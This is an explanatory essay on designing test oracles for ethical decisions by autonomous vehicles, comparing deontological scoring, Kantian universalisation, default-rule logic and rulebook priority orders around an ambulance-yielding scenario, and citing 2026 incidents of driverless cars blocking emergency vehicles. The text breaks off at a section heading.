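# Test oracles for ethical decisions in autonomous vehicles: deriving verdicts from deontological, utilitarian and virtue-ethical theories

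## What a test oracle is and what it must judge here

A test oracle is the part of a software test that decides whether the program's behaviour is acceptable. A tester gives the program some input, and the oracle, which can be a person or a procedure, judges what the program did and gives a verdict, usually pass or fail. The term goes back to work by William Howden in 1978.

Some of a driverless car's decisions call for ethical judgement. A car that holds its lane while an ambulance waits behind it may be working as its engineers intended and still be doing something wrong. In 2023, Akintunde, Brandão and colleagues at King's College London proposed in *On Testing Ethical Autonomous Decision-Making* that testers could derive the oracle for such cases from an ethical theory. They sketched oracles for deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics.

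### A sorting routine and its oracle

For example, the system under test might be a routine that sorts numbers. A tester gives it 3, 1, 2 and it returns 1, 2, 3. A suitable oracle checks that no number in the output is smaller than the one before it, and that the output contains exactly the numbers that went in. The verdict is pass if both checks succeed and fail otherwise. The oracle doesn't need access to the routine's code.

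Even here a careless tester can get the oracle wrong. Without the second check, the oracle would pass a routine that returns an empty list for every input. It is just as easy to write an oracle that fails a correct routine. Suppose the routine sorts people by surname and the list contains two Smiths. Either Smith may come first, but an oracle that compares the output with a single stored answer will fail a routine that puts them in the other order.

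*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey of the field by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines the standard terms for these two faults. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. The oracle that lets the empty list through is unsound, and the oracle with one stored answer is incomplete. Both definitions rely on a "ground truth", an imagined oracle that always gives the right answer, but Barr and colleagues concede that nobody can know what it would answer outside trivial cases.

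In the survey's formal definition, a test oracle is a partial function from sequences of stimuli and responses to true or false. "Partial" means that the function has no value for some sequences. For those, a tester can report a third verdict, inconclusive, which matters more when testing ethical decisions than when testing a sorting program.

The oracle problem is the difficulty of distinguishing desired behaviour from potentially faulty behaviour for a given input. Barr and colleagues regard it as the bottleneck of automated testing. Researchers had spent nearly four decades on generating test inputs automatically, and far less effort on checking the outputs. Of the 694 publications on oracles from 1978 to 2012 in their survey, 317 dealt with oracles written as formal specifications and 245 with oracles that testers derive from other material, such as an earlier version of the program.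 Another 76 concerned faults that are obvious without a specification, such as crashes. The remaining 56 covered what to do when no automatic oracle exists and a person has to check each result.

A simulator can detect a collision, the closest driving equivalent to a program crash, without any theory of ethics. The same check would miss what is wrong with a stationary, undamaged car that is blocking an ambulance.

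### The ambulance

Akintunde and colleagues build their proposal around this situation. An autonomous car driving in city traffic learns over a radio link between vehicles that an ambulance on an urgent call is approaching, and receives the ambulance's position and movement. The car can make way or stay where it is, and its choice may help or harm the ambulance's patient.

The situation becomes useful for testing once the harm caused by making way varies. In the easiest version, the car can pull into free space at the side of the road without causing any harm. In a harder version, the only space is so tight that the car will damage another car as it pulls over. In the hardest, the car can clear the lane only by hitting a pedestrian. Almost everyone would say that the car should make way in the first version and stay put in the last. People may reasonably differ about the second, and they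 may want to know how badly the patient needs the ambulance and how much damage the other car would suffer.

An ethical driving decision is harder to judge than the sorting routine's output, partly because nobody has written down the correct answer. Sorting can be specified in one sentence, but a driver can make way for an ambulance by pulling right, pulling left, speeding up to the next junction or stopping, and the right choice depends on the street. In the sorting example the oracle only had to allow for the two Smiths, but here it must allow for dozens of acceptable manoeuvres.

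The car's behaviour can also vary between runs of the same scenario because autonomous systems are typically stochastic, as Akintunde and colleagues point out. A sorting routine that fails once is faulty, but if a car makes way in 97 of 100 simulated runs (an illustrative figure), an oracle can judge each run and somebody still has to decide whether three failures mean the car fails the test. Barr and colleagues allow for a probabilistic oracle, which returns a number between 0 and 1 instead of true or false. That number is the probability that one observed run is acceptable. It differs from the share of runs in which the car misbehaves, and a tester may need both.

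The last difficulty, which does not arise in sorting, is that people disagree about the standard itself. Two programmers who disagree about whether a list is in order can look up the definition, but a paramedic, an insurer and the owner of the damaged car have no definition to consult, and each may hold a defensible view. More computing power or better sensors would not remove this disagreement.

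### Obstruction on real roads

Driverless cars have already blocked emergency vehicles. On March 1, 2026, a gunman killed three people and injured 15 in Austin, Texas. A driverless Waymo taxi stopped in the middle of a street and blocked an ambulance responding to the shooting, according to an emergency medical services commander's testimony reported by The Austin Chronicle. The ambulance took another route. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes a video in which a police officer moves the car within two minutes of arriving. Waymo said the car had immediately begun a U-turn to clear the way (CBS News, *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies*). The city's emergency medical chief did not believe the delay affected any patient.

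A second obstruction that night drew less attention. Firefighters had set up a corridor for ambulances and found four or five Waymo cars queued at a junction, with ambulances backing up behind them. The Austin Chronicle reports that police and fire crews tried for several minutes to wave the cars on while the traffic light went through several cycles. The cars moved only after the crews contacted Waymo's remote assistance staff.

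A case in Dallas is less clear. After a gas explosion killed three people at an apartment building, a deputy constable found an empty Waymo partly blocking the fire trucks' route, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion*. Waymo disputes this, and told KERA News (2026) that the car was in the middle of a three-point turn, yielding to passing traffic, on a street that "remained clear". People have to agree on what the car did before they can argue about whether it acted wrongly.

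In a letter to developers dated July 8, 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, described a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders (NHTSA, 2026). It classed the inability to detect and respond to emergency scenes as a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that these scenes are rare edge cases.

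Since July 1, 2026, section 38751 of California's Vehicle Code, reproduced by FindLaw, has required companies that run cars without a human operator on board to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. Officials may also send a message marking an emergency area, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced regulations in April under which a company whose cars ignore such an area risks having its permit restricted or suspended. A further law, which the governor signed on September 30, adds penalties of up to $10,000 per vehicle for blocking first responders for more than 30 minutes, starting in July 2028, according to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle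 Manufacturers* (2026).

Rules of this kind are convenient for testers because the oracle has to do little more than measure time, but they don't address most of the ambulance problem. The officer in Austin needed about two minutes to clear the street, far less than the 30 minutes that the coming California penalty requires. A deadline for answering the telephone also gives no guidance on whether a car should scrape another car to let an ambulance through, so an oracle for that choice needs a different source.

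### Percepts, actions and traces

Before a tester can use an ethical theory to reach verdicts, they need a description of the car to which the theory can be applied. Akintunde and colleagues take theirs from Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Their description contains a set of percepts, Prc, and a set of actions, Act. A percept is one item of input the car receives from its surroundings, and an action is one thing the car can do. In a test, the tester takes the place of the surroundings by supplying a sequence of percepts, p, and observes the car's response, an action a. The recorded sequence of percepts and actions from one run is called a trace.

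In the ambulance example, p might consist of the radio message about the ambulance, then a camera image of a car in the next lane, then one of a pedestrian at the kerb. Act might contain "hold the lane", "pull right" and "pull left". To apply a theory based on an action's effects, the tester must also model the environment in which those effects occur.

The model is deliberately simple and treats the car as a black box, so a tester can apply it to another company's vehicle without seeing the software. As a result, it leaves out intentions. If Waymo is right about Austin, the car was trying to clear the way when it blocked the ambulance, but a trace of percepts and actions contains only the movement. The 2023 paper leaves beliefs, desires and intentions to later extensions.

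What goes into Act also matters. If the set contains steering angles and speeds, a trace is close to raw measurement, and the ethical rules become hard to state. If it contains "give way" and "block the ambulance", the rules are easy to state, but someone has to classify the car's movements before the oracle can start. The Dallas dispute is about that classification, because the deputy saw a car blocking the road and the company saw one turning around and yielding. An oracle that takes "blocking" as its input cannot settle which of them was right.

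### From test generation to stakeholder review

The 2023 architecture places the oracle in a loop that starts from an ethical model, a set of rules or values that one party wants to test against. A test generator uses this model and the system under test to search the huge space of traffic situations for the few worth running. It can look for situations that would quickly reveal a breach of the model, such as an ambulance approaching when there is free space at the roadside. It can also look for dilemmas, in which the available actions have similar ethical standing, which test the ethical model more than the car. Akintunde and colleagues want the generator to cover all pairs of conflicting actions, so that it tests every clash between two duties.

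Next, the car, or its software in a simulator, runs the generated tests and produces a trace for each. The traces go to the conformance analyser, which contains the oracle. The oracle compares the car's behaviour with what the ethical model requires and issues a verdict on each test.

Stakeholders or ethicists then review a selection of passed and failed tests and mark the verdicts they disagree with. Each disagreement is a counter-example to the ethical model. A learning module uses these counter-examples to adjust the model, and the loop repeats with new tests.

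The loop stops when the reviewers raise no more counter-examples. By then the oracle's verdicts match the reviewers' judgement, at least on the tests they saw, but the car may still be failing many of its tests. Reviewers see only a sample, so if it contains no case in which a car hits a pedestrian to clear the lane, they will not challenge the model's treatment of that case. The paper therefore calls for a selection that represents the car's overall behaviour, but it gives no procedure for making one.

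Akintunde and colleagues call their work an initial proposal, and it contains no experiments. They had not yet run the loop on any vehicle and were still developing a simulation environment for it. They also set aside the question of whether a machine can be a full ethical agent, because a tool for evaluating its decisions is useful either way.

They also do not try to resolve disagreements between stakeholders. Each party may run the loop separately and arrive at a different ethical model, so the same trace may pass under one model and fail under another. The paper treats these conflicting results as material for negotiation, and the approach is meant mainly to help groups with little power over how companies design these systems. A residents' association could use such a tool to show exactly where a vehicle departs from what its members consider right, but not to prove that their view is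 correct.

### What the three theories evaluate

The paper offers three templates for an ethical model in this architecture, each taken from a major theory. *Testing Ethical Decision-Making in Autonomous Systems* (Mousavi, 2023), a set of slides on the same project, lists the theories under "meta-ethics", but they are normative theories, which state what makes conduct right. Metaethics is the study of what moral claims mean and whether any of them are true.

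Deontology judges an action by whether it accords with a set of duties or rules, and a good outcome does not excuse a breach. The ambulance example involves at least three duties: to respect human life, to give way to ambulances and to avoid damaging other people's cars. In the easy version the car can honour all of them. In the other two it has to break one, so a deontological oracle needs a ranking of duties as well as a list. The template supplies the ranking by giving each action a value. On this view the car that blocked the ambulance in Austin breached a duty, whether or not any patient was harmed.

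Utilitarianism is the best-known form of consequentialism, the family of theories that judge an act by its results. The result it counts is well-being, summed over everyone affected. Act utilitarianism applies this test to each act, while rule utilitarianism applies it to rules, favoring those that would do most for well-being if people followed them. The oracle includes the damaged car, the injured pedestrian and the patient in the ambulance in one calculation and puts a value on the total. In the Austin case, if the emergency medical chief was right that the blockage changed nothing for the victims, an act utilitarian who counts only actual results would fault the car for little more than a detour and the use of an officer's time. One who counts the results a driver could have expected would judge the car more harshly.

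Virtue ethics evaluates the agent's character. A good action shows a good character, such as a considerate or courageous one, and a single action is only a sample of that character. The 2023 paper uses a variant called exemplarism, which measures an agent by its resemblance to an exemplar, a person whose conduct others take as the standard. For a car, the exemplar is a "robotic saint". One oracle checks how closely the car's behaviour matches the saint's across many situations, and a second measures whether the match improves as the traces get longer. Akintunde and colleagues admit that this theory is challenging to test, but it draws attention to evidence that a verdict on one incident would miss. A virtue ethicist would give a pattern of behaviour, such as the one reported in Austin, more weight than any one blocked ambulance. According to The Austin Chronicle, a police lieutenant there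 told the city council's committees that officers had noticed since July 2023 that driverless cars struggled with human traffic control and obeyed traffic signals more readily than police directions.

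## The deontological oracle: a value for each action

A deontological oracle needs a value for each action the car can take, whatever becomes of the patient in the ambulance. In the template that Akintunde and colleagues propose, the objective function Obj supplies these values: it takes an action from Act and returns an element of a set of values, Val. The tester feeds the car a sequence of percepts p, records the last action a that the car produces in response, and compares it with the ideal action after the same percepts. The car passes if

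Obj(ideal after p) − Obj(a after p) ≤ ε

The ideal action is called the reference action, and the difference on the left is called the shortfall. The tolerance, ε, is the largest shortfall that still passes. Finding the reference action and choosing ε are separate problems. In the examples below, the reference action is the available action with the highest value.

The paper lets Val be discrete or continuous, as long as any two values have a distance between them. The formula needs more than that, because it subtracts values, which requires numbers on a scale. A distance shows only how far apart two values are, not which is better. Mousavi's slides take the absolute value of the difference, which makes it a distance again. The two versions agree whenever the reference action is the best one available. If the tester has chosen a poor reference and the car does better, the subtraction gives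 a negative number and the car passes. With the absolute value, the car fails if it beats the reference by more than ε. The subtraction is the safer choice for an ethical test, since a tester has no reason to fail a car for acting better than the reference.

### Forbidden, neutral and obligatory

The simplest Val in the paper has three members, Forbidden, Neutral and Obligatory, each a distance of 1 from the next. Suppose an ambulance approaches, and giving way is obligatory, holding the lane is neutral and ramming the ambulance is forbidden (the last two labels are illustrative). Giving way is then the reference action. Holding the lane falls short of it by 1, and ramming the ambulance by 2.

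If ε is below 1, only giving way passes. If ε is 1, holding the lane also passes, even though the test is meant to check the duty to give way. On this scale, a tolerance of 1 makes every obligation optional. If ε is 2, every action passes.

The label on holding the lane is also suspicious. In ordinary reasoning about duties, if giving way is obligatory then failing to give way is forbidden, which would put holding the lane two steps below the reference action. Yet holding the lane is harmless on almost any other stretch of road. Obj gives both cases the same value because its only input is the action, although the wording "a after p" in the formula suggests that the percepts should matter too. A tester can work around this by including the circumstances in the action's name, so that "hold the lane" is neutral and "hold the lane in front of an ambulance on call" is forbidden. The tester then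 makes much of the ethical judgement when naming the action, before the oracle calculates anything.

### The paper's numbers

For the ambulance example, Akintunde and colleagues use numbers instead of labels. Not giving way to the ambulance has the value −1, damaging a car −0.5 and hitting a person −2. They give no value for pulling into free space. We use 0 in the table because this action breaches none of the three duties. We calculated the shortfalls ourselves.

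| Version | Making way | Blocking | Reference action | Shortfall of the other action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free space at the roadside | 0 | −1 | Making way | 1 |
| Making way damages a car | −0.5 | −1 | Making way | 0.5 |
| Making way hits a pedestrian | −2 | −1 | Blocking | 1 |

According to the paper, a car that blocks the ambulance to avoid damaging another car fails, and a car that blocks it to avoid killing or seriously injuring a pedestrian passes. The second verdict holds at any tolerance ε, because blocking is the reference action in that case and its shortfall is 0. The first holds only if ε is below 0.5. At exactly 0.5 the car passes, because the formula allows equality. If the tester sets ε to 1, even a car that runs over the pedestrian to clear the lane passes.

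These values belong to what the paper calls the agent-centred form of deontology, which concerns what the agent does, while the patient-centred form concerns the person affected. Blocking the ambulance scores −1 here whether the person inside has a broken wrist or a stopped heart. This is a reasonable way to state a duty to give way, but a paramedic might well want the two cases to score differently.

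The numbers also don't account for risk. In the paper's example, the car doesn't pull over because it *may* damage another vehicle. If the chance of a scrape were, say, one in ten, someone would have to decide whether pulling over counts as "damaging a car" before Obj could return a value.

### The slides' numbers

Mousavi's slides use a different scheme, in which killing has the value −1, giving way +1 and damaging a car −1. They assign no value to blocking the ambulance, so this section treats that as 0. Because the scheme includes a reward as well as penalties, one movement can earn both. Pulling right into the pedestrian, for example, earns +1 for giving way and −1 for killing. The tester needs a rule for combining the two values, and the slides don't provide one.

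If the tester adds the values, killing the pedestrian to make way scores +1 − 1 = 0, the same as blocking the ambulance. The shortfall is 0, so a car that runs over the pedestrian passes at every tolerance. Damaging another car to make way also scores 0, so blocking the ambulance to spare that car passes too, although the paper counts this as a failure.

If only the worst value counts, the movement that kills the pedestrian scores −1, and blocking becomes the reference action. The car that runs over the pedestrian now fails at any tolerance below 1. But damaging another car also scores −1, so a car that scrapes its neighbour to let an ambulance through fails at the same tolerances, while the car that blocks the ambulance passes. The paper again gives the opposite verdicts for these last two cars.

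No rule that uses only the values can reproduce the paper's two verdicts. Killing a pedestrian and damaging a car have the same value, so the pedestrian version and the damaged-car version both give the pair +1 and −1. The rule must therefore return the same verdict for both, but the paper's verdicts differ. Changing the value of blocking doesn't fix this. The tester has to give killing a lower value than damaging a car.

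### One movement, several descriptions

Philosophers of action have long known this difficulty. In Donald Davidson's example from 1963, a man flips a switch and thereby turns on the light, illuminates the room and alerts a prowler he doesn't know is there. He moved his finger only once, and whether he did something wrong depends on which description of that movement a duty applies to. The same is true of a car that moves one metre to the right.

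The paper's example avoids the problem only because each option breaches at most one duty. Suppose the car scrapes its neighbour and still fails to clear the lane. Adding the two values gives −1.5, while taking the worst gives −1, the same as blocking the lane without a scratch. If only the worst value counts, a car that is already blocking the ambulance can damage any number of other cars without lowering its score. That seems wrong and is a reason to prefer adding, but adding has a worse problem.

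A tester can avoid both rules by giving a value to every combination of breaches. With three duties there are eight combinations, few enough for a residents' association to discuss one by one in an evening. With ten duties there are 1,024, so the tester would need some rule to set most of the values, though reviewers could still correct any that look wrong.

This leaves open who chooses the descriptions. *Explaining Non-monotonic Normative Reasoning using Argumentation Theory with Deontic Logic* (2024) describes a system that ranks legal principles and uses the ranking to decide whom to protect. If a driver called Roger is replaced by an automated driver, Roger counts as property instead of a life, and the duty to protect Pongo, who is alive, takes precedence. Reclassifying Roger changes the outcome even though the ranking stays the same. Reclassifying an action can likewise change the verdict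 of an oracle that assigns a value to each action, and a company that wants good results has an interest in how its car's movements are classified.

### Five damaged cars and one person

Suppose a car can avoid hitting a person only by swerving into a row of parked cars. Adding up the paper's values gives −2 for damaging four parked cars, the same as for hitting the person, and −2.5 for damaging five. In the five-car case, hitting the person is therefore the reference action, and a car that swerves scores 0.5 below it.

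Many deontologists would say this refutes the method. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017), describe deontological ethics as marked by fixed, inviolable principles, which its defenders hold whatever the consequences of breaking them. If the duty not to kill is absolute, no amount of property damage outweighs it. A sum of finite penalties can't represent an absolute duty, because the penalties for enough small breaches will always add up to more than the penalty for a large one.

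One response is to replace the single number with several. Akintunde and colleagues call their values a rough indication of relative importance and say that the domain often needs to be more complex, for example multi-dimensional. An action's value could be a list of how many people are hit, ambulances blocked and cars damaged, in that order. The oracle compares the first count and moves on to the next only if there is a tie. Damaging five cars without hurting anyone then ranks above hitting one person, and so would damaging five hundred. The shortfall also becomes a list, so the tester needs a tolerance for each entry. The same strict ordering applies between the second and third counts, so the car would have to wreck a whole street of parked cars to avoid blocking one ambulance.

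A tester who wants to keep a single number can make the penalty for hitting a person large enough to outweigh any damage to cars in the tests. If no scenario contains more than 20 cars, total damage never goes below −10, so a value of −11 for hitting a person is enough (our arithmetic). Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, object to this kind of repair in a system by Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson that scores options on several duties, such as doing good and respecting autonomy. They imagine a company that sends an innocent manager to prison on false testimony, which benefits ten thousand other people. To rule that out, the system has to score the violation of her autonomy at −10,001. If only one shareholder gained, −2 would be enough. Hooker and Kim see no reason why the worth of the manager's autonomy should depend on how many people would profit from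 violating it.

I find their objection convincing against weights that change from case to case, but less convincing against a weight the tester fixes once.

A fixed weight amounts to a threshold, and some deontologists accept thresholds. According to threshold deontology, a duty holds until keeping it would cause enough harm, and beyond that point the consequences determine what is right. For example, it might be wrong to kill one person to save two but permissible to kill one to save a thousand. Under the paper's numbers, the threshold for hitting a person is four damaged cars, which hardly any threshold deontologist would defend. Most would say that property doesn't count towards the threshold. Critics ask why a thousand lives should suffice when 999 don't. Defenders can answer that many moral boundaries are vague, but a tester building an oracle still has to choose an exact number.

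Absolutists have a different difficulty. Sometimes every option kills somebody, and an oracle that fails every killing will then fail the car whatever it does. *Ethical Dilemmas in Strategic Games* (2019) avoids this by defining the cost of an action as the smallest number of people it is guaranteed to kill, above the unavoidable minimum. If one action kills one person and the only alternative kills three, their costs are 0 and 2. The cost depends on the alternatives, so it behaves like a shortfall measured in deaths. The same work considers a policy, once suggested by a Mercedes-Benz manager, that counts only people inside the vehicle. The formula stays the same, but pedestrian deaths add nothing to the cost. Under either policy, an action that kills somebody nine times in ten is not guaranteed to kill anyone, so the formula counts it as zero deaths.

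### Judging only the last action

The oracle evaluates only the last action in the trace, so a car passes if it clips a cyclist, drives on and then pulls over correctly for an ambulance.

The tester can fix this by applying the oracle to every prefix of the trace, starting with the first percept and the action that followed it, then the first two percepts, and so on to the end. This takes no extra runs because the tester has already recorded the whole trace, and the test now fails at the step where the collision with the cyclist happened.

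Testing every prefix can fail a car before it has had time to act. Half a second after the radio message about the ambulance arrives, the car is still in its lane because no car can move instantly, so it is judged to be blocking the ambulance. A duty to give way therefore needs a deadline, and the template has no place for one. Testing every prefix can also miss small faults that add up. If ε is 0.4 and a car falls short by 0.3 at each of ten steps (illustrative figures), it passes every time, although its total shortfall is 3.

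The oracle can also miss a fault that creates the dilemma. Suppose the car ignores the message for ten seconds while there is free space beside it. The space then fills up, and the car can clear the lane only by hitting a pedestrian. From then on, blocking is the reference action, so the car passes every remaining step. The fault was the delay, which the oracle will detect only if Obj gives a low value to waiting while there is still room.

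### Testing the reason for an action

Two cars stay in their lane while a pedestrian is standing where they would have to go to leave it. One stays because it has detected the pedestrian. The other ignores all radio messages and would have stayed in its lane even on an empty street. The oracle gives both actions the same value, and both cars pass.

More tests would expose the second car, since it would fail the version with free space. Varying the scenario in this way recovers some of what the oracle loses by treating the car as a black box, but not everything that deontologists care about. Under the doctrine of double effect, which Govindarajulu and Bringsjord set out to automate, intended harm is worse than harm that is merely foreseen, even if the consequences are the same. Two drivers can leave identical traces when only one of them intended the harm.

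Immanuel Kant's ethics also starts from reasons. One version of his central principle, the formula of universal law, tells people to act only on principles that they could will everyone to follow. Hooker and Kim turn this into a test. They describe an action together with the agent's reasons as an action plan, C ⇒ A: if conditions C hold, do A. The plan passes if the agent can rationally believe that everyone with the same reasons could act the same way while those reasons still applied. Writing s for the agent, the condition is

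◇ₛ Possible( ∀x (C(x) ⇒ A(x)) ∧ C(s) ∧ A(s) )

where "Possible" means physically possible and ◇ₛ means that s can rationally believe what follows.

In one of Hooker and Kim's examples, an ambulance driver is late for an appointment with his boss. Traffic is heavy, and he switches on the siren because he expects to get away with it. Described this way, the plan passes, because ambulance drivers are so rarely late for their bosses that all of them could do this without anyone cracking down. But if he would also use the siren when late to collect his children from day care, his real reason is that it is important to be on time. The plan then fails, because if every ambulance driver acted on that reason, the city would start monitoring sirens and nobody would get away with it. Hooker and Kim therefore require the plan to be "maximal", meaning as general as it can be while still describing the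 agent's reasoning correctly.

This is also their answer to the problem of several descriptions, since the description that counts is the one in the agent's reasons. In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) add that the test yields a factual claim, which they call a test proposition. If an ambulance's policy is to use the siren on every trip because it saves time, the test proposition is that sirens would still save time if all ambulances did this. Evidence that drivers would start to ignore sirens counts against this claim, and a researcher can collect that evidence without taking a view on ethics.

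In the original example, the test gives different verdicts on the same movement depending on the car's reason for it. A car that holds its lane because the other cars will clear a path fails, since if every car did so, no path would open and the reason would no longer hold. A car that holds its lane because a pedestrian is in the way passes, since every car could do the same. But a car that holds its lane to avoid scratching its neighbour also seems to pass. If every car did this, ambulances would be stuck, but the cars would still avoid scratches, as intended. The universalisation test alone therefore doesn't reproduce the paper's verdict on that car.

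Kim and colleagues have two further principles, respect for other people's autonomy and a duty to maximise utility among the options that remain. They illustrate autonomy with a pedestrian who dashes in front of a car while another car follows closely behind. Failing to brake is incompatible with whatever the pedestrian had planned to do next. Braking is compatible with the plans of the driver behind, because a collision is possible but not certain, so the car should brake. An earlier version of the work, *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2019), remarks that this case can be decided from the physics and that surveying drivers would add little. However, the argument needs a sharp line between certain harm and likely harm, because they allow braking even if the driver behind will probably not stop in time.

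To apply these principles, a tester has to know the car's reasons, and a trace doesn't contain them. Hooker and Kim treat the programmer as the agent, so they evaluate the rules the programmer wrote. Kim and colleagues accept that the part of the system that makes ethical decisions must therefore consist of explicit rules. For a system that learned its behaviour from data, they suggest extracting rules that approximate it, but the reliability of the verdict then depends on how accurate the approximation is. A tester without access to the software could vary one condition at a time to see which ones change the car's behaviour. This would help to find the maximal plan, but it would take many runs for each rule.

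### Automated Kantian ethics

Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, has gone furthest in turning universalisation into working software. She represents a maxim, Kant's term for a principle of action, as a circumstance, an act and a goal, for example "When short of cash, falsely promise to repay a loan, in order to get easy money". The program prohibits a maxim if acting on it would no longer achieve its goal once everyone adopted it. It prohibits the false promise because lenders would stop lending.

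Singh wrote this in about 100 lines on top of an existing logic of obligation, in Isabelle, a program that constructs and checks proofs. Given a few background facts, the formalization proves that lying is prohibited and joking is permissible. Both acts consist of saying something false, so an oracle with one value for "saying something false" could not separate them. They differ in their goals, since only a lie has to be believed to work.

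She also compared her version with two others on eight properties that Kantian ethics should have, for example that obligations never contradict each other. Hers has all eight, an earlier formalisation by Moshe Kroy has two, and the underlying logic has none. The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because she developed the program against these tests. The tests also only check fidelity to Kant, so they don't show that the program would judge a car's actions well.

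The oracle's weak point is its input. In Singh's example, John Doe writes his name into the circumstance of a maxim about lying for easy money, and the maxim survives universalisation because few people share his name. Singh acknowledges this limitation. Someone must decide which circumstances are morally relevant, and turning a real situation into a maxim remains an open problem. For a car, the tester can read the circumstance from the percepts and the act from the trace. The goal has to come from elsewhere, perhaps from design documents or the quantity the planning software optimises. The tester must also supply the facts about how other people would react.

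### Rules with exceptions

Mousavi's slides cite another approach for the deontological oracle, which uses rules without numerical values. *Ethical System Formalization using Non-Monotonic Logics* (Ganascia, 2007) models ethical duties as default rules, which hold unless an exception applies. Unlike classical logic, a non-monotonic logic allows a conclusion to be withdrawn when new information is added, as often happens in everyday reasoning.

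Ganascia's example is an old dispute between Kant and the French writer Benjamin Constant over whether you may lie to a murderer who asks where your friend is hiding. Ganascia wrote three programs for this case in answer set programming, a technique in which a solver finds every set of conclusions (an "answer set") that is consistent with the rules.

The first program, modelled on Aristotle, picks the least unjust action. Ganascia first encoded lying and murder as bad without ranking them. Half the answer sets contained the lie and half the truth. When he added a rule that a lie is better than a murder, only the answer sets with the lie remained. The Kantian program requires the truth, because nobody could trust anyone in a society that recognised a right to lie. The third program follows Constant, who held that we owe the truth only to people who deserve it. All its answer sets contain the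 lie, and Ganascia notes that he didn't have to state that lying is better than betraying a friend. But the program still relies on a similar comparison, because it decides who deserves the truth by checking whether the worst result of telling it is worse than a lie.

The ambulance example fits this format well. The rule could be to give way to an ambulance unless doing so would hit a person. After the radio message, the oracle derives that the car must give way, and it withdraws that conclusion when the camera image of the pedestrian arrives. Damage to a car is not an exception, so the car must still give way in the tight space. Both verdicts match the paper's, and under this rule damage to any number of cars would not justify hitting someone.

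The tester also needs to add a separate prohibition on hitting people. The exception only releases the car from its duty to give way. *Explaining Non-monotonic Normative Reasoning using Argumentation Theory with Deontic Logic* points out for its own logic that cancelling an obligation does not make the action forbidden. Without the added prohibition, a car that drove into the pedestrian anyway would break no rule.

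Default rules require the least information from a tester of all these methods. The tester needs to know only what the car did and which exceptions applied, not why the car acted, and in a simulator the tester controls both the ambulance and the pedestrian. The solver treats an exception as absent unless something establishes it, so the tester must decide whether to judge the car by what was on the road or by what its sensors reported. If fog hides the pedestrian from the camera, judging by what was on the road fails a car that would pass if judged by its sensor reports.

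## Actions that cannot be ranked: partial orders and the inconclusive verdict

In the tight-space version of the ambulance example, the car must either scrape the vehicle next to it or hold up the ambulance. Akintunde and colleagues rank these outcomes by assigning them values of −0.5 and −1, but reviewers have to agree on such values and may be unable to. They could be sure that hitting a pedestrian is worse than either outcome and still decline to rank a dented door against a delay for a patient with a broken wrist. In the slides, Mousavi lists "partial orders among actions" as a problem for the deontological oracle but offers no solution there.

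A partial order ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. A single number for each action can't represent this, because one of any two numbers is larger unless they are equal. Once Obj gives each action a number, the oracle ranks them, even if the ethical theory does not. Subtracting one number from the other also puts dents and delays on the same scale.

### Equal, unranked and unknown

The small-improvement argument, for which the philosophers Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang are known, is a reason for testers not to give unranked actions the same value. Suppose the reviewers think that neither scraping the car nor holding up the ambulance is better. A scratch one centimetre shorter is certainly better than the original scratch. If the two original options were equal, the shorter scratch would also be better than holding up the ambulance. But the reviewers will probably still be undecided,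 so the original options were not equal.

Raz concludes that such options are incomparable. Chang thinks they can still be compared and calls them "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. A tester can leave that dispute open, since on either view no pair of numerical scores can represent how the two options stand to each other.

The reviewers would react to the shorter scratch in the same way if one option were better and they didn't know which. The argument therefore rules out equality without showing whether the options are unranked or their ranking is unknown. A tester can partly separate these two cases by supplying missing facts. If the reviewers reach a decision on hearing that the patient's heart has stopped, they were short of information. If they know everything about the patient and the dent and still decline to choose, the tester should record the pair as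 unranked in their ethical model, since more data would not help.

### Rulebooks

Engineers at the driverless-car company nuTonomy developed a way to write down a ranking that leaves some pairs unordered. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) define a rule as a function r that takes a whole trajectory and returns a number, which is zero if the trajectory complies and larger the worse the violation. A speed rule might return the number of seconds above the limit. A rule against hitting people might return the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that braking before an unavoidable collision still reduces the violation. The trajectory includes everyone else's movements as well as the car's. A trace of the car's percepts and actions may not contain all of these movements, but a simulator can record them.

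A rulebook is a finite set of rules with a pre-order of priority. In a pre-order, every item ranks at least as high as itself, and if A ranks at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C. Two rules can then stand in three relations, and *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives an example of each: avoiding collisions has priority over using turn signals correctly, staying in the drivable area has the same rank as respecting the direction of the lane, and the safety of property and the safety of animals are incomparable.

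The priorities of the rules determine the ranking of the trajectories. Write x ≲ y for "x is at least as good as y". Then

x ≲ y if, for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a rule r′ > r with r′(x) < r′(y)

The relation x ≲ y means that for every rule x violates more than y does, x violates some higher-priority rule less than y does. If x ≲ y holds and y ≲ x doesn't, x ranks above y. If both hold, x and y are equivalent. Censi and colleagues prove that this happens only when x and y violate every rule to the same degree. If neither holds, x and y are unranked.

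For the ambulance, a tester could rank "hit nobody" above both "don't block an ambulance" and "don't damage cars", with no priority between those two. No number of dented cars could then outweigh hitting a person. Making way ranks above blocking when there is free space and below it when a pedestrian is in the way. In the tight space, neither action ranks above the other. This matches what most people would say about the three versions, and the tester doesn't have to invent any numbers.

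### An obstacle in the lane

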